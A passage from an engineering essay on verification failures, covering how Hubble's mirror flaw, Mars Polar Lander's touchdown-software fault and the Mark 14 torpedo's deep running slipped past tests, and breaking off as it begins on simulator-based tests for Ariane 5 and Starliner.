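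The team also suggested testing the finished telescope with a flat mirror about 12 inches (0.3 m) across. Light would travel out through the telescope, bounce off the flat mirror and come back, which might reveal any gross error. The test would have been similar in scale to the focus test that engineers later carried out, but its purpose would have been to find a fault in the mirror's shape.

Rodney found no record of what happened to these recommendations. NASA's board says that an advisory group made such a proposal late in the project and that nobody seriously considered it. Cost and schedule contributed, but the main reason was that the managers did not think a gross error was a realistic possibility. They might have thought differently if they had asked opticians, who knew that other telescopes of Hubble's type had suffered from spherical aberration. Members of Perkin-Elmer's own technical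 advisory group knew this history and still did not press for the data.

Another check was possible because Perkin-Elmer, on NASA's instructions, had ordered a backup mirror from Eastman Kodak, whose null correctors had a completely different design. Testing either company's mirror with the other's equipment would have shown that their equipment disagreed. Rodney suggests that the companies could also have tested their correctors against the same inverse corrector.

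Neither happened. The two companies were competitors, and although Perkin-Elmer reviewed Kodak's methods, they shared little other technical experience. NASA treated Kodak's mirror as a spare and as a competing candidate for use in the telescope. In July 1990, when Perkin-Elmer's mirror was already in orbit, a panel of optical experts recommended testing Kodak's mirror with both companies' equipment.

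### What can be said for Perkin-Elmer and NASA

The people who dismissed these readings were dealing with several crises at once. In 1981 and early 1982, the sensors that help point the telescope had serious technical problems, engineers were struggling to keep the mirrors clean enough for ultraviolet light, and the whole programme faced possible cancellation. Assembly Magazine's *Remembering the Assembly--and Repair--of the Hubble Space Telescope* says that Perkin-Elmer had deliberately underbid at $69.4 million and that the contract grew to $450 million. When polishing ended, all the contradictory pictures were available, but managers abandoned the final review of the test data and reassigned the team to save money.

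A full test of the assembled telescope would also have been expensive, costing about as much as the optical assembly itself by NASA's estimate. It required a flat mirror as large as the telescope's own, and testing that flat mirror would have required a spherical one about 15% larger. The expense was a good reason not to do a full-precision test, but it didn't apply to the Hartmann test or the 12-inch mirror. Managers believed a test was worth doing only if it was as accurate as those of the individual mirrors, the same mistake that led Perkin-Elmer to discount the inverse corrector.

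The board admitted that its judgements benefited from hindsight. It knew which of the three instruments was wrong, while the engineers had to work that out from conflicting results. Still, some engineers suspected the faulty instrument at the time, and the 1981 review team named the fault as a possibility without knowing that it existed.

The US Justice Department took a harder view, asserting that the companies knew or should have known about the defect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hughes, Perkin-Elmer to Pay U.S. for Hubble Telescope Flaw*. Perkin-Elmer agreed to pay $15 million and Hughes $10 million, but the settlement did not decide whether the companies had known about the defect or only should have. Hughes described its share as a gesture of goodwill towards a valued customer, and others in the industry worried that the government was starting to make contractors pay for honest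 mistakes.

### The New Technology Telescope

The European Southern Observatory (ESO) had a similar problem with its New Technology Telescope in Chile. The German company Carl Zeiss polished the 3.58-metre main mirror, and ESO (1988) announced that it had accepted the telescope's optics on the basis of test results in May of that year. But the mirror was the wrong shape. Noethe, in *Active Optics in Modern, Large Optical Telescopes*, attributes this to an error in assembling the null lens, but does not say which part was out of place.

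The two errors were close in size. Noethe's figure for the spherical aberration corresponds to a wavefront error of about 3.5 µm at the mirror's rim, compared with 4.5 µm for Hubble. The smaller aberration spread 80% of a star's light over a circle 0.7 arcsecond across, exceeding the uncorrected telescope's limit of 0.4 arcsecond.

ESO's engineers found the error in March 1989, while preparing the telescope for its first astronomical pictures. They used an image analyser, which works out the shape of the light waves from a real star and so doesn't depend on the null lens. *"First Light" in the NTT* (Wilson, 1989) reports that the spherical aberration was about five times the expected maximum. Warm air above the mirror could explain the variations between measurements, but a fixed error remained, so the team accepted that the telescope had a real fault, although they did not yet know its source.

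They could also correct it. The telescope had active optics, a system of adjustable supports that push on the back of a fairly thin mirror to change its shape. Noethe says that without this system Zeiss would have had to polish the mirror again. The correction used much of the available force, so the engineers transferred most of it to permanent springs. The correction also limited the telescope's tilt to about 75 degrees from the vertical.

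ESO's team deserves credit for believing its instrument, but this was easier for ESO than for Perkin-Elmer. ESO had designed the analyser to find errors in the finished telescope, and accepting its results meant adjusting some supports. At Danbury, the contrary readings came from instruments used for other purposes, and taking them seriously could have meant months of repolishing on a project that was already late. Later telescope makers could point to Hubble to help justify the extra work. *The 2.5 m Telescope of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* cites Hubble in describing how the Sloan team checked its null lens with a computer-generated hologram.

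## Mars Polar Lander: the touchdown software and the test with miswired sensors

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It turned its antenna away from Earth as planned to enter the atmosphere, and never made contact again. Investigators think its software probably shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground because it had recorded a false touchdown signal about a minute earlier. Eighteen months before the landing, engineers had run a test that might have exposed this fault. The touchdown sensors gave no readings during the test because of a wiring error, whereas Hubble's makers had seen unwelcome readings. The engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

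Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the lander for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed NASA's Mars programme. The most detailed account of the loss is JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board under John Casani. An independent team under Thomas Young examined six recent missions and published its findings in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000).

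### The planned landing

According to a landing-day timeline by Baalke (1999), the lander would enter the atmosphere at 6.9 km per second. A parachute would open about 9 km above the surface, and the heat shield would drop away. Ninety seconds before touchdown, while the lander still hung from the parachute, its three folded legs would swing out and lock. At a height of about 1.6 km, the lander would separate from the parachute and start its engines.

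A radar measured the lander's height and speed, but only down to about 40 m. According to the board's technical findings in JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the designers had used one antenna for both sending and receiving to save money and weight, and the radar could not switch between the two fast enough to measure shorter distances. At 40 m, with the lander descending at 13 m per second, the software would turn the radar off and rely on gyroscopes and accelerometers. The engines would slow the lander to 2.4 m per second by a height of 12 m and hold that speed until a foot touched the ground.

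The engines then had to stop within 50 milliseconds. If they kept firing with one foot on the ground, they could tip the lander over, so the software could not wait for all three feet to land. Each leg had a Hall-effect sensor, a magnetic switch that produced a voltage when the leg met the surface. The software would stop the engines at the first signal from any leg. If the sensor on the first leg to land failed, the signal from the second leg would stop them.

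The sources give different heights for the opening of the legs. JPL's board says they opened at about 1.5 km with the parachute still attached, but the lander should already have left its parachute by then. The landing chart by Young's team gives 4.8 km, 257 seconds after entry, which agrees better with Baalke's timeline and with the board's own statement that the legs had finished opening 253 seconds after entry. The software fault works the same way at either height.

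### How the software stored a false touchdown

The part of the software that watched the legs, the touchdown monitor, used six variables:

- Touchdown Monitor: whether the monitor is running
- Current Touchdown Indicator: the sensor's latest reading, true for contact and false for no contact
- Last Touchdown Indicator: the reading before that
- Indicator State: whether the leg has touched down
- Indicator Health: whether the sensor is good or failed
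- Event Enabled: whether the software may stop the engines.

The monitor started about 12 minutes before the lander was due to reach 40 m. It ran 100 times a second, and on each pass it did the following for each leg:

1. It copied the current reading into the last reading.
2. It took a new current reading from the sensor.
3. If both readings were true, it set Indicator State to true.
4. If Indicator State was true, the sensor's health was good and Event Enabled was on, it stopped the engines.

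The designers required two true readings in a row so that a single stray one would not register as a touchdown. But the third step could set Indicator State only to true, so once the software had recorded a touchdown for a leg, it kept that record even if later readings were false.

At 40 m, a separate routine ran once and checked the two latest readings from each leg's sensor. No foot could be on the ground at that height, so if both readings indicated touchdown, the sensor had to be faulty, and the routine marked its health as failed. The routine then switched on Event Enabled.

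Suppose a leg locks into place and the jolt turns its sensor on for 26 ms, starting 3 ms after a reading. Engineers call such a brief false signal a transient. The leg's variables then change as follows.

| Time | Sensor | Last reading | Current reading | Indicator State | Indicator Health | Event Enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | off | false | false | false | good | no |
| 10 ms | on | false | true | false | good | no |
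| 20 ms | on | true | true | true | good | no |
| 30 ms | off | true | false | true | good | no |
| 40 ms | off | false | false | true | good | no |
| About 63 seconds, health check at 40 m | off | false | false | true | good | yes |
| Next pass, engines stop | off | false | false | true | good | yes |

By the time the lander reached 40 m, the sensor would have read "no contact" more than 6,000 times in a row. The health check would have correctly passed it, because the sensor was working. But the check used the latest readings, while the software decided whether to stop the engines using the stored state, which was a minute out of date.

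Lockheed Martin's programmers later corrected the code for NASA's next lander, planned for 2001, by adding one line between the second and third steps:

Indicator State = False

With that line, the software recomputes Indicator State on every pass, regardless of earlier results. In the example, Indicator State would return to false at 30 ms and the engines would keep running at 40 m. A real touchdown would still stop the engines just as quickly, because two true readings would set the state to true within the same pass.

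### The fall from 40 metres

At 40 m the lander was moving at 13 m per second. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 m/s², so without its engines the lander would have hit the ground at

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 21.6 m per second

or nearly 50 miles per hour. JPL's board gives 22 m per second in one passage and about 20 in another, and the calculation supports the first figure. The fall would have taken a little over two seconds. The impact speed was nine times the planned 2.4 m per second, which means about 80 times the energy, and the board concluded that the lander could not have survived it.

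The original design, from September 1996, would have let the software use the sensors only below 12 m. Engineers later changed this to 40 m, the height at which the radar switched off. In a fall from 12 m, where it would already have slowed to 2.4 m per second, the lander would have hit the ground at just under 10 m per second. That is four times the planned speed, but less than a quarter of the energy of a fall from 40 m.

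### A requirement lost between two documents

Some engineers knew that the sensors could give a false signal when the legs opened, and the lander's system requirements contained a sentence meant to deal with it: "the use of the touchdown sensor data shall not begin until 12 meters". If the programmers had discarded all sensor data from before that point, the false signal would have been harmless.

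Programmers worked from a second document, the software requirements specification. It included the same sampling rate, health check and rule about two readings in a row, but omitted that sentence. It also required the software to be able to check for touchdown whether or not engine shutdown was enabled. A programmer who followed the specification had no reason to clear the early readings.

The omission also affected the tests. Unit tests check whether individual pieces of software meet their written requirements. Since the specification didn't contain this requirement, nobody wrote a unit test for it, and it was also missing from the list of requirements to verify on the whole spacecraft. JPL's board found that nobody had tested it at either level.

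Including the missing sentence might not have saved the lander, because it gave no reason for the rule and did not mention transients. A programmer could have read it as an instruction not to stop the engines above 12 m, which the code already obeyed. A test based on the same reading would also have passed. The board criticized both the omission of the requirement and its wording, which did not identify the danger it was meant to prevent.

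There was also a sensible reason for the early sampling. Sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on other missions, so the software was required to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the load constant. In hindsight, the board thought it would have been better to take no readings until the lander was 40 m above the surface, long after the legs had stopped shaking.

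### The 1997 leg test and the code review

On 16 June 1997 engineers tested the opening of a landing leg and recorded a transient from its sensor, but nobody recognised why it mattered. On 30 June Lockheed Martin held a walkthrough of the touchdown code, in which engineers go through a program together to look for mistakes. The engineer responsible for the Hall-effect sensors was not there. JPL's board thought this engineer would probably have known about the transient and could have told the programmers.

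The board could only guess why the programmers had not learned of the mechanical engineers' results by another route. The mechanical engineers may not have passed the results on in time, or they may have told a systems engineer, who assumed that the rule about 12 m (later 40 m) had taken care of the problem. The programmers may also never have explained to the mechanical engineers how the software detected touchdown, in which case the mechanical engineers would not have known that a pulse of a few hundredths of a second could matter.

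People on the project had little time for such conversations. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Many important technical areas had only one person. According to JPL, the project had to deliver its lander for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, which was much cheaper than earlier planetary missions. Young's team estimated that the lander and its companion, Mars Climate Orbiter, were underfunded by at least 30%.

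### A passed test for a different sensor fault

Engineers tested the software with a simulated sensor that was stuck on, so it signalled contact all the time. At 40 m the health check found two readings that indicated contact, marked the sensor as failed and ignored it. The engines kept running until the other sensors detected the simulated landing. JPL's board says this gave the engineers "some confidence" in the software.

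The test was sound for the fault it covered, a sensor stuck on, and the code handled that fault properly. A stuck sensor would still be on at 40 m, where the software checked for faults, so the lander could survive it. A sensor that had given a false signal for 26 ms and then recovered would look healthy at that check, and the lander could not survive the earlier signal.

The code had another, similar safeguard. If the card that passed sensor signals to the computer reported an error before the lander reached 40 m, the software counted the reading as false. The programmers had protected the lander against the false readings they expected, but nobody had told them that a working sensor and card could deliver a real voltage at the wrong time.

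### The system test of 4 June 1998

The best chance to find the fault came on 4 June 1998, when engineers opened the legs of the assembled spacecraft with the flight version of the touchdown code running. The test combined the sensors, the moving legs and the software, which different groups had developed and tested separately.

The legs opened and no touchdown signal appeared. Technicians then pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, and there was still no signal. They had connected the sensors as the wiring drawing showed, but the drawing was wrong, so nobody could monitor the sensors' response. The transients probably occurred, according to JPL's board, but the miswired test could not detect them.

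This test gave a false pass on whether opening the legs caused a false touchdown signal. A good lander with correctly wired sensors would also have produced no signal. The absence of a signal is hard to rely on in a test like this, because it is the result engineers hope for and also the result a disconnected instrument always gives.

Pushing on the footpads was a good check. The technicians made a contact they knew was real and looked for the corresponding signal. This crude form of calibration revealed the wiring error. After the technicians rewired the sensors and pushed again, the software registered a touchdown.

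That second push showed that the sensors were now connected, but not how they would respond when the legs snapped open. The engineers now knew that the earlier deployment result was invalid because the miswired sensors could not send a signal, yet nobody repeated the deployment with the wiring corrected. After the loss, the board recommended rerunning any important test once engineers have fixed a mistake in its setup.

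JPL's board says only that a second deployment "might have detected the software logic problem". *NASA orders sweeping changes after Mars failures* (Harwood, 2000) quotes Young as saying, more firmly, that the system test should have identified the spurious signals. The board's caution seems justified, because a transient alone would not have stopped any engines.

The engineers would have had to continue the test to the simulated 40 m point to see the engines stop. If they had recorded only the sensor signals, they would have seen a short pulse much like the one from June 1997, and they could have overlooked its importance again.

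### The review two days before the landing

JPL had one more opportunity to find the fault in the touchdown software. On 23 September 1999, Mars Climate Orbiter flew into the Martian atmosphere because Lockheed Martin had supplied navigation data in English instead of metric units. JPL then assembled more than 50 senior technical experts to identify how the lander might fail during its descent and check whether the project had dealt with each danger.

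The experts' list included a premature signal from a touchdown sensor. They asked about it and had no concerns after Lockheed Martin described the software and its testing. Their final report is dated 1 December, two days before the landing. Harwood (2000) points out in *Landing gear problem could have doomed Mars probe* that engineers could have sent the lander a software correction during the flight if they had known about the problem.

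The experts had identified the right failure. But they relied on documents, interviews and an account of what the software was supposed to do, and the software did something else. Running the code with a brief sensor pulse before the lander reached 40 m would have revealed the difference.

### An accidental button press

A test of the 2001 lander, which was similar to the one NASA had lost, revealed the fault in January 2000. A test engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early in the landing sequence, noticed the mistake and let go. Later in the run the software stopped the engines prematurely, which surprised the engineer and led to an investigation of the code.

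In the stuck-sensor test, the false signal had stayed on. The engineer's mistake produced one that came and went, like the signal produced when a leg locks into place, so it tested for this fault better than anything the project had planned.

Investigators then needed to know whether real transients lasted long enough to cause a false touchdown indication. With readings 10 ms apart, a pulse shorter than 10 ms can never produce two true readings in a row, and a pulse of 20 ms or more always does. For a pulse of T ms between those lengths, the result depends on when the pulse starts. If all starting times are equally likely, the probability of two true readings is (T − 10)/10, so a 12 ms pulse causes a false indication one time in five and a 16 ms pulse three times in five.

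Tests on a development model and on the lander's own legs had produced transients with average durations of 5 to 33 ms. JPL's board says most of these tests showed transients long enough to stop the engines early. Six tests showed none, but engineers suspected a problem with the sensor or the leg. The lander's own legs must have been tested before launch, so the project already had evidence of the danger.

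The development model's legs had opened many times, and wear might have changed the transients. Mars Polar Lander's legs would have been opening for only the third time at Mars. Engineers therefore put the 2001 lander in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures and opened all three legs twice. The transients lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 ms in the first run, and 16, 12 and 25 ms in the second. The 26.5 ms pulse would have stopped the engines in the first run, and the board's analysis found that both the 16 ms and 25 ms pulses would have done so in the second.

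The designers had let any one leg stop the engines so that a dead sensor could not prevent a shutdown, but this also meant that a false signal from any of the three legs could stop them too early. Even if every leg had produced a pulse of only 12 ms, the chance that at least one would have registered as a touchdown was 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming that the pulses started independently.

Requiring more consecutive readings would not have easily solved the problem. A 33 ms pulse can cover four readings, so the software would have had to wait for five. After a real touchdown, collecting five readings could take 50 ms, the whole time allowed for stopping the engines. Clearing the stored state avoids this conflict.

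Young said that the sensors had tripped in four of five tests on the 2001 lander, according to Harwood. With only five tests, four or more failures would occur about 19% of the time even if the true chance were one in two. But the durations measured on the other legs also indicate that a false touchdown was very likely on any given landing.

### Why the cause is probable and not proven

The lander sent no data during its descent because it had no transmitter for that phase. The project had a rule against spending money on anything that did not directly contribute to a safe landing. JPL's board thought this was a reasonable choice for a single project but not for a series of Mars missions, because without descent data the next team could learn almost nothing from a failure.

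The board considered 33 possible failures and rated seven as plausible, which meant that neither the design, the tests nor the flight data counted against them. Besides the early shutdown, they included:

- loss of control because fuel had moved between the tanks
- a landing on ground too steep or rough to survive
- a parachute that settled over the lander.

The board called the early shutdown the most probable cause. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, Casani (2000) described the evidence for it as "compelling" but added that no flight data supported it, so the other causes remained possible.

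NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), by Young's team, says that nobody can know whether the lander reached the final, powered part of its descent, but that if it did, an early engine shutdown was "almost certain". The tests support the second claim well, but they can't show that the lander was still working when it reached an altitude of 40 m.

Two small probes, together called Deep Space 2, travelled with the lander and were meant to hit the ground about 60 km away. They also fell silent, which the touchdown software cannot explain, so there is some reason to wonder whether it caused the lander's loss. If the lander had failed to separate from the stage that carried all three to Mars, the probes could not have separated either, and that single fault would explain all three losses. JPL's board examined this possibility closely and thought it unlikely, since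 engineers had tested the separation circuits before launch. The probes also had weaknesses of their own, and nobody had put a complete, powered one through an impact test, so it is plausible that they failed separately from the lander.

The later history of the 2001 lander also suggests that the missing line of code might not have been the only thing preventing Mars Polar Lander from landing safely. NASA cancelled the 2001 lander's mission after the losses, later revived the spacecraft as Phoenix and landed it on Mars in May 2008. NASA's *Zealots and Skeptics* (2013) recounts that, before the landing, the Phoenix team used a longer test programme to find and correct more than a dozen additional problems with the landing system, including faults in the way the radar worked.

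## The Mark 14 torpedo: a depth recorder that made the same error as the depth control

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its newest submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, ran about 10 feet (3 m) deeper than its crews set it. The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, had fired the torpedo many times over a test range with a depth recorder on board, and the recordings had shown the right depth. Newport's staff had checked the recorder before and after each run, and it always passed.

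The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for Newport, covered the failures in its official history. In the chapter *Torpedoes*, Rowland and Boyd (1953) admit most of the mistakes but defend the weapon. Milford (1996) gives the clearest technical explanation, in the Naval Submarine League's *Submarine Review*.

### How the torpedo held its depth

Water pressure rises steadily with depth, so a torpedo can control its depth by sensing pressure. *Guiding Torpedoes*, a training text, describes an air-filled chamber sealed with a thin metal diaphragm that presses against a spring. A crew member sets the depth by adjusting the spring. If the torpedo goes too deep, the extra pressure bends the diaphragm, and levers move the rudders to bring it back up.

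Older torpedoes relied mainly on a pendulum that kept them from diving or climbing at more than 1 degree, so they could use up most of their range recovering from the dive after launch. The Mark 14 used the newer Uhlan gear, which relied mainly on the pressure reading and let the torpedo recover almost at once. When the designers adopted this gear, they also moved the pressure sensor from the front of the torpedo to the tail, where there was more room and the sensor was close to the rudders.

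The new position caused depth errors because water flowing past a torpedo changes the pressure on its skin. *Pressure Distribution Measurements on the MK 14-1 and MK 15-1 Torpedoes*, Levy's wartime report from the California Institute of Technology, gives measurements of this effect on models 2 inches wide. The pressure was higher than in still water at the tip of the nose and the end of the tail, and lower over the 83% of the hull in between. The Mark 14's sensor was in the low-pressure part of the tail, so the depth gear responded as if the torpedo were too shallow and steered it down.

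### Why the recorder showed the right depth

For a test run, Newport replaced the warhead with an exercise head, which held liquid ballast and a depth and roll recorder. Vose (2004), whose father was Newport's production officer and who explored the station as a teenager, describes the recorder in *The Reasons for Failure of our World War II Naval Torpedoes*. Clockwork pulled a paper tape under two markers. Water pressure moved one marker to record the torpedo's depth, and a pendulum moved the other to record its roll. Each recorder had its own calibrated scale.

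Vose has no doubt that the recorders were accurate. But Milford points out that a recorder lowered into still water or placed in a pressurised tank reads correctly because no water is flowing past it. These checks properly calibrate the recorder, but only for when it is stationary.

On the torpedo, the recorder sat just behind the curved nose. The pressure there was also too low, and by almost the same amount as at the sensor in the tail. At a true depth z and a speed v, an instrument on the hull reads a depth of

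z + C × v²/(2g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and C, the pressure coefficient, depends on where the instrument is. C is negative wherever the pressure is too low. The depth gear steers the torpedo until its own reading equals the set depth s, so the torpedo actually runs at

z = s − C(gear) × v²/(2g)

and the recorder shows

s + [C(recorder) − C(gear)] × v²/(2g)

The recorder's reading therefore differs from the set depth only by the difference between the two errors. If the errors are equal, the recorder shows the depth that the crew set, however deep the torpedo is running. This common-mode error arose because the designers had put the two pressure sensors at opposite ends of the torpedo, in places where the flow happened to have nearly the same effect, and not because anyone had copied a mistake from one instrument to the other.

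### How large the flow error could be

At its high speed of 46 knots, or 23.66 m per second, the torpedo's dynamic pressure, the pressure needed to bring the oncoming water to a stop, equals that of

23.66² / (2 × 9.81) ≈ 28.5 m of water

An error of 3 m is only about a tenth of that. With C = −0.11, a torpedo set to run at 3 m would run at about 6.1 m, while the depth gear and the recorder both read 3 m.

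The pressure error grows with the square of the speed and doesn't depend on depth, as Levy's measurements confirm. At the Mark 14's low speed of 31.5 knots, the dynamic pressure equals 13.4 m of water, and the same coefficient gives an error of 1.5 m, less than half the error at high speed. Increasing the speed therefore made the torpedo run deeper, as well as making it harder to dodge.

The coefficient of −0.11 is illustrative, chosen because it produces a 10-foot error. The calculation shows only that flow could have caused the whole error, and heavier warheads also contributed.

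### Heavier warheads and lighter exercise heads

Submariners wanted more destructive power, and the Bureau increased the explosive charge in steps from 507 pounds of TNT to 668 pounds of Torpex, a stronger explosive. This made the torpedo heavier, especially at the nose. To keep a nose-heavy torpedo level, the rudders must constantly steer it upwards. The depth gear makes them do this only when it senses that the torpedo is too deep, so the torpedo settles below its set depth.

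Newport's tests did not show this because the exercise heads no longer matched the warhead. A Mark 14 was heavier than the water it displaced and would normally sink at the end of its run. The exercise head was therefore filled with liquid that it expelled after the run, so that the torpedo floated to the surface for a boat to collect. The filled head had closely matched the warhead for years, until the Bureau enlarged the warhead. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes with real warheads that contained no live explosive, but too seldom to reveal the problem.

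Accounts differ on how much of the error came from weight. The Naval Undersea Museum mentions only the heavier warheads. Milford concludes that weight and flow were two independent problems. In early 1942 the Bureau attributed 4 feet of error to weight. If that was right and the total error was 10 feet, flow caused only 6 feet and the coefficient was closer to −0.06.

The fleet's own exercises missed the error even though they used real ships, because crews always set practice shots to run under the target to avoid damaging it or the torpedo. A torpedo set to pass 10 feet below a ship would still pass under it if it ran 20 feet below, and nobody measured the distance. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), the Navy counted these tests as successes because the torpedoes had passed under the ships as planned.

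The Bureau relied on Newport to check the depth, and Newport relied on the recorder. Newport also sent each torpedo to the fleet with a log of its test results so that officers could allow for its quirks, but the depth figures in the log came from the same recorder.

### Nets, mud and a four-foot error

Newport also occasionally measured depth by firing a torpedo through a net and looking for the hole. This test did not depend on pressure, but it was slow and expensive. It could also be inaccurate, because the slightest current pushed a net out of line and a wet net hanging in the sea had different dimensions from one laid out on the ground. Newport therefore discounted the net results when they disagreed with the recorder.

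Perkin-Elmer made a similar choice when it discounted the less precise of its null correctors. A sagging net could not have measured a torpedo's depth to within a few inches, but it could have revealed a 10-foot error, which is nearly six times the torpedo's 21-inch diameter. Newport could also have hung the net in slack water or measured it in place.

In 1938 a group of destroyers held a battle practice off Coronado, California, and half of their torpedoes malfunctioned. The water was 90 feet deep, yet many torpedoes came up with mud on their exercise heads. After what Rowland and Boyd call "a heated exchange of letters", the Bureau sent a torpedo officer to investigate. The officer found signs of poor maintenance and rough handling, and gave this evidence more weight than the mud.

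Rowland and Boyd rightly treat the mud as a missed warning about deep running, although these were destroyer torpedoes, not Mark 14s. The torpedoes probably had some other fault as well, because an error of 10 feet would not take a torpedo to the bottom in 90 feet of water unless it was already running very deep. The officer may have been right about the maintenance, but the torpedoes had gone far deeper than intended, and that was a good reason to check Newport's depth measurements by another method.

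In October 1941 Newport finally got a bad result from the Mark 14, which its staff interpreted as the torpedo running 4 feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. On 5 January 1942 the Bureau announced a 4-foot error in the Mark 10, an older torpedo in service since 1915. In February and March, after a direct order from the Bureau's chief, Newport retested the Mark 14 and got the same 4-foot result. The Bureau informed the submarine commander at Pearl Harbor on 30 March and the rest of the submarine force on 29 April.

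Letters from the time show that Newport and the Bureau blamed the light exercise heads. This explanation was reasonable and partly correct, which may have made it easier to stop looking for other causes. The recorder can show an error caused by weight, because a heavy torpedo settles below the depth its control gear is set to hold, but not an error caused by flow, which affects both readings equally. If Newport measured the 4 feet with the recorder, repeating the test would have confirmed the part of the error that the recorder could detect and missed the rest again.

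### Why the Bureau kept its confidence

By then submarine captains had plenty of evidence of their own. On 24 December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four ships and missed with all 12, including the last four torpedoes, which it fired from a textbook position. In January *Seadragon* fired eight and got one hit. Cox reports that because the torpedoes had worked in prewar tests, the Bureau at first blamed the captains, some of whom lost their commands.

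In a patrol report from April and May 1942, Jim Coe, captain of *Skipjack*, complained about travelling 8,500 miles to learn something that "might be determined any morning within a few miles of a torpedo station" (quoted in the Naval Historical Society of Australia's *Local Australian/USA Submarine Initiative Helps Turn the Tide of War Against Japan*, 2017).

In the official history, Rowland and Boyd blame the Bureau's "misplaced confidence in its own past work", reinforced by contradictory reports from the fleet. They deny that it was covering up old mistakes. A captain might have missed because he misjudged the target's speed. Some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their shots, while others in the same waters, with the same equipment, reported under 10%. Rowland and Boyd also blame excessive secrecy and badly applied cost-cutting.

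The cost of testing is a weaker excuse for the depth error than for the torpedo's other faults. A Mark 14 cost about $10,000, and firing one with a live warhead destroyed it. But a torpedo fired through a net to check its depth could carry an exercise head and float up afterwards. The theory of how flow changes pressure was available in the 1930s, although Milford thinks most of the design engineers probably did not know it. Newport had held a monopoly on American torpedoes since 1923 and worked largely apart from other engineers.

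*Damn the torpedoes*, a study from Montana State University, argues that the Bureau's denial was inevitable, given how organisations construct knowledge. That seems too strong, because the Navy could have chosen not to isolate Newport. Milford notes that the same Bureau, at about the same time and under similar secrecy, brought in three outside companies to help develop its gun-aiming equipment.

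The Bureau also maintained that the Mark 14 was basically a good torpedo. According to Rowland and Boyd, it was getting better results than British and German torpedoes even before the depth was corrected. But the German navy had almost the same set of torpedo faults, and convicted four senior officers over them, so this was not a demanding comparison. The American figures were also unreliable. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported only nine failed contact exploders in more than 1,800 shots, which was wrong according to the official history. The Mark 14 became dependable once its faults were fixed, and it remained in service for decades.

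The depth error hid faults in the exploder, the device that set off the warhead, which made the results harder to interpret. The exploder was supposed to fire on contact or when it sensed a ship's magnetic field overhead. If a torpedo passed far below a ship without exploding, nobody could tell whether the exploder was faulty. Sometimes the magnetic feature fired under a ship that the torpedo should have struck, so a shot that had run too deep looked like a success. After crews corrected the depth, premature explosions became obvious. When they disconnected the magnetic feature in 1943, they found that the contact mechanism often failed on a square hit.

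### The net tests of 1942

By June 1942 American submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production. Charles Lockwood, who had recently taken command of the submarines in the Southwest Pacific, decided to measure how deep the torpedoes ran without waiting for the Bureau's approval. The only special equipment was a fishing net, which his staff hung across Frenchman's Bay at Albany, in Western Australia.

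On 20 June Coe's *Skipjack* fired a torpedo at the net from 850 yards (780 m). According to WW2DB, a history website, it was set for 10 feet and made a hole at 25. After two more shots the next day, Lockwood's staff calculated an average error of 11 feet. An account from the Naval Submarine League gives errors of 11 to 15 feet. These figures can't all be exact, because if the three errors averaged 11 feet and one was 15, the other two averaged 9, which is below the League's range. Still, all the reported errors are more than twice the 4 feet that Newport had found.

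According to Milford, the Bureau rejected the result, citing "improper torpedo trim conditions", meaning that the torpedoes had the wrong weight or balance. This was a fair concern, but by the Bureau's own theory, a torpedo ran shallower with a light exercise head than with a warhead. If Lockwood's exercise heads were too light, the error in combat would have been even larger than the net showed. The Bureau also suggested that Lockwood save his scarce torpedoes.

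Lockwood repeated the test anyway. On 18 July the submarine *Saury* fired four or five torpedoes, depending on the source. According to WW2DB, they were set for 10 feet, one missed the net and three went through it at 21 feet. The error was therefore 11 feet, the same as the average in June.

Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then pressed the Bureau, and Newport ran new tests. The official history leaves out Lockwood and attributes that summer's net firings to an order from the Commander in Chief of the US Fleet, a post King also held. On 1 August 1942 the Bureau notified the fleet that the Mark 14 ran 10 feet deeper than set.

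Crews began setting their torpedoes 10 feet shallower once the Bureau knew the size of the error, even though it did not yet know the cause. A fixed correction worked because nearly all shots were at high speed. If flow caused most of the error, the same correction at low speed would have made a torpedo run several feet too shallow. Engineers later moved the torpedo's pressure opening inside its midsection, where water could enter but did not rush past. For the recorder, Levy advised leaving the opening where it was and correcting the readings.

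## Ariane 5 and Starliner: tests in which a simulator replaced the faulty part

Newport fitted exercise heads in place of warheads. Spacecraft builders use more elaborate stand-ins, usually computers programmed to behave like the missing equipment. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket and Boeing's Starliner capsule both passed tests in which a simulator replaced the faulty part. Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, but Starliner's engineers found the fault while the capsule was in orbit and sent up a correction before it landed.

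### Why engineers use stand-ins

Nobody can test a whole spacecraft on the ground without substitutes. A test bench can't reproduce a rocket's acceleration, and firing the engines after every software change would cost far too much. The real part may also be unfinished, or in another company's building. *ASAP urges NASA to build cross-program computer test capability for Artemis* (Sloss, 2020) reports that separate programmes built the rocket, the crew capsule and the launch-site systems for NASA's Moon missions. Each programme tested its computers in its own laboratory, connected to emulators that exchanged the same signals as the other two programmes' equipment. NASA's safety advisory panel wanted a laboratory with all the real computers in it, but even that laboratory would have simulated the engines and mechanical parts.

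Simulators also have advantages. Engineers can repeat exactly the same flight as often as they like, and they can make a simulator fail on command, whereas they would have to damage a real unit to do that.

A test that replaces a part with a simulator shows only that the rest of the system works with the simulator. To conclude that the system will work with the real part, engineers have to assume that the two behave alike. But the people who write a simulator can include only the behaviour they know about, which is what the specification describes and perhaps some failures they have thought of. The test can therefore expose faults in the equipment connected to the simulator, but not an unknown fault in the part it replaces.

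### How Ariane 5 lost its guidance

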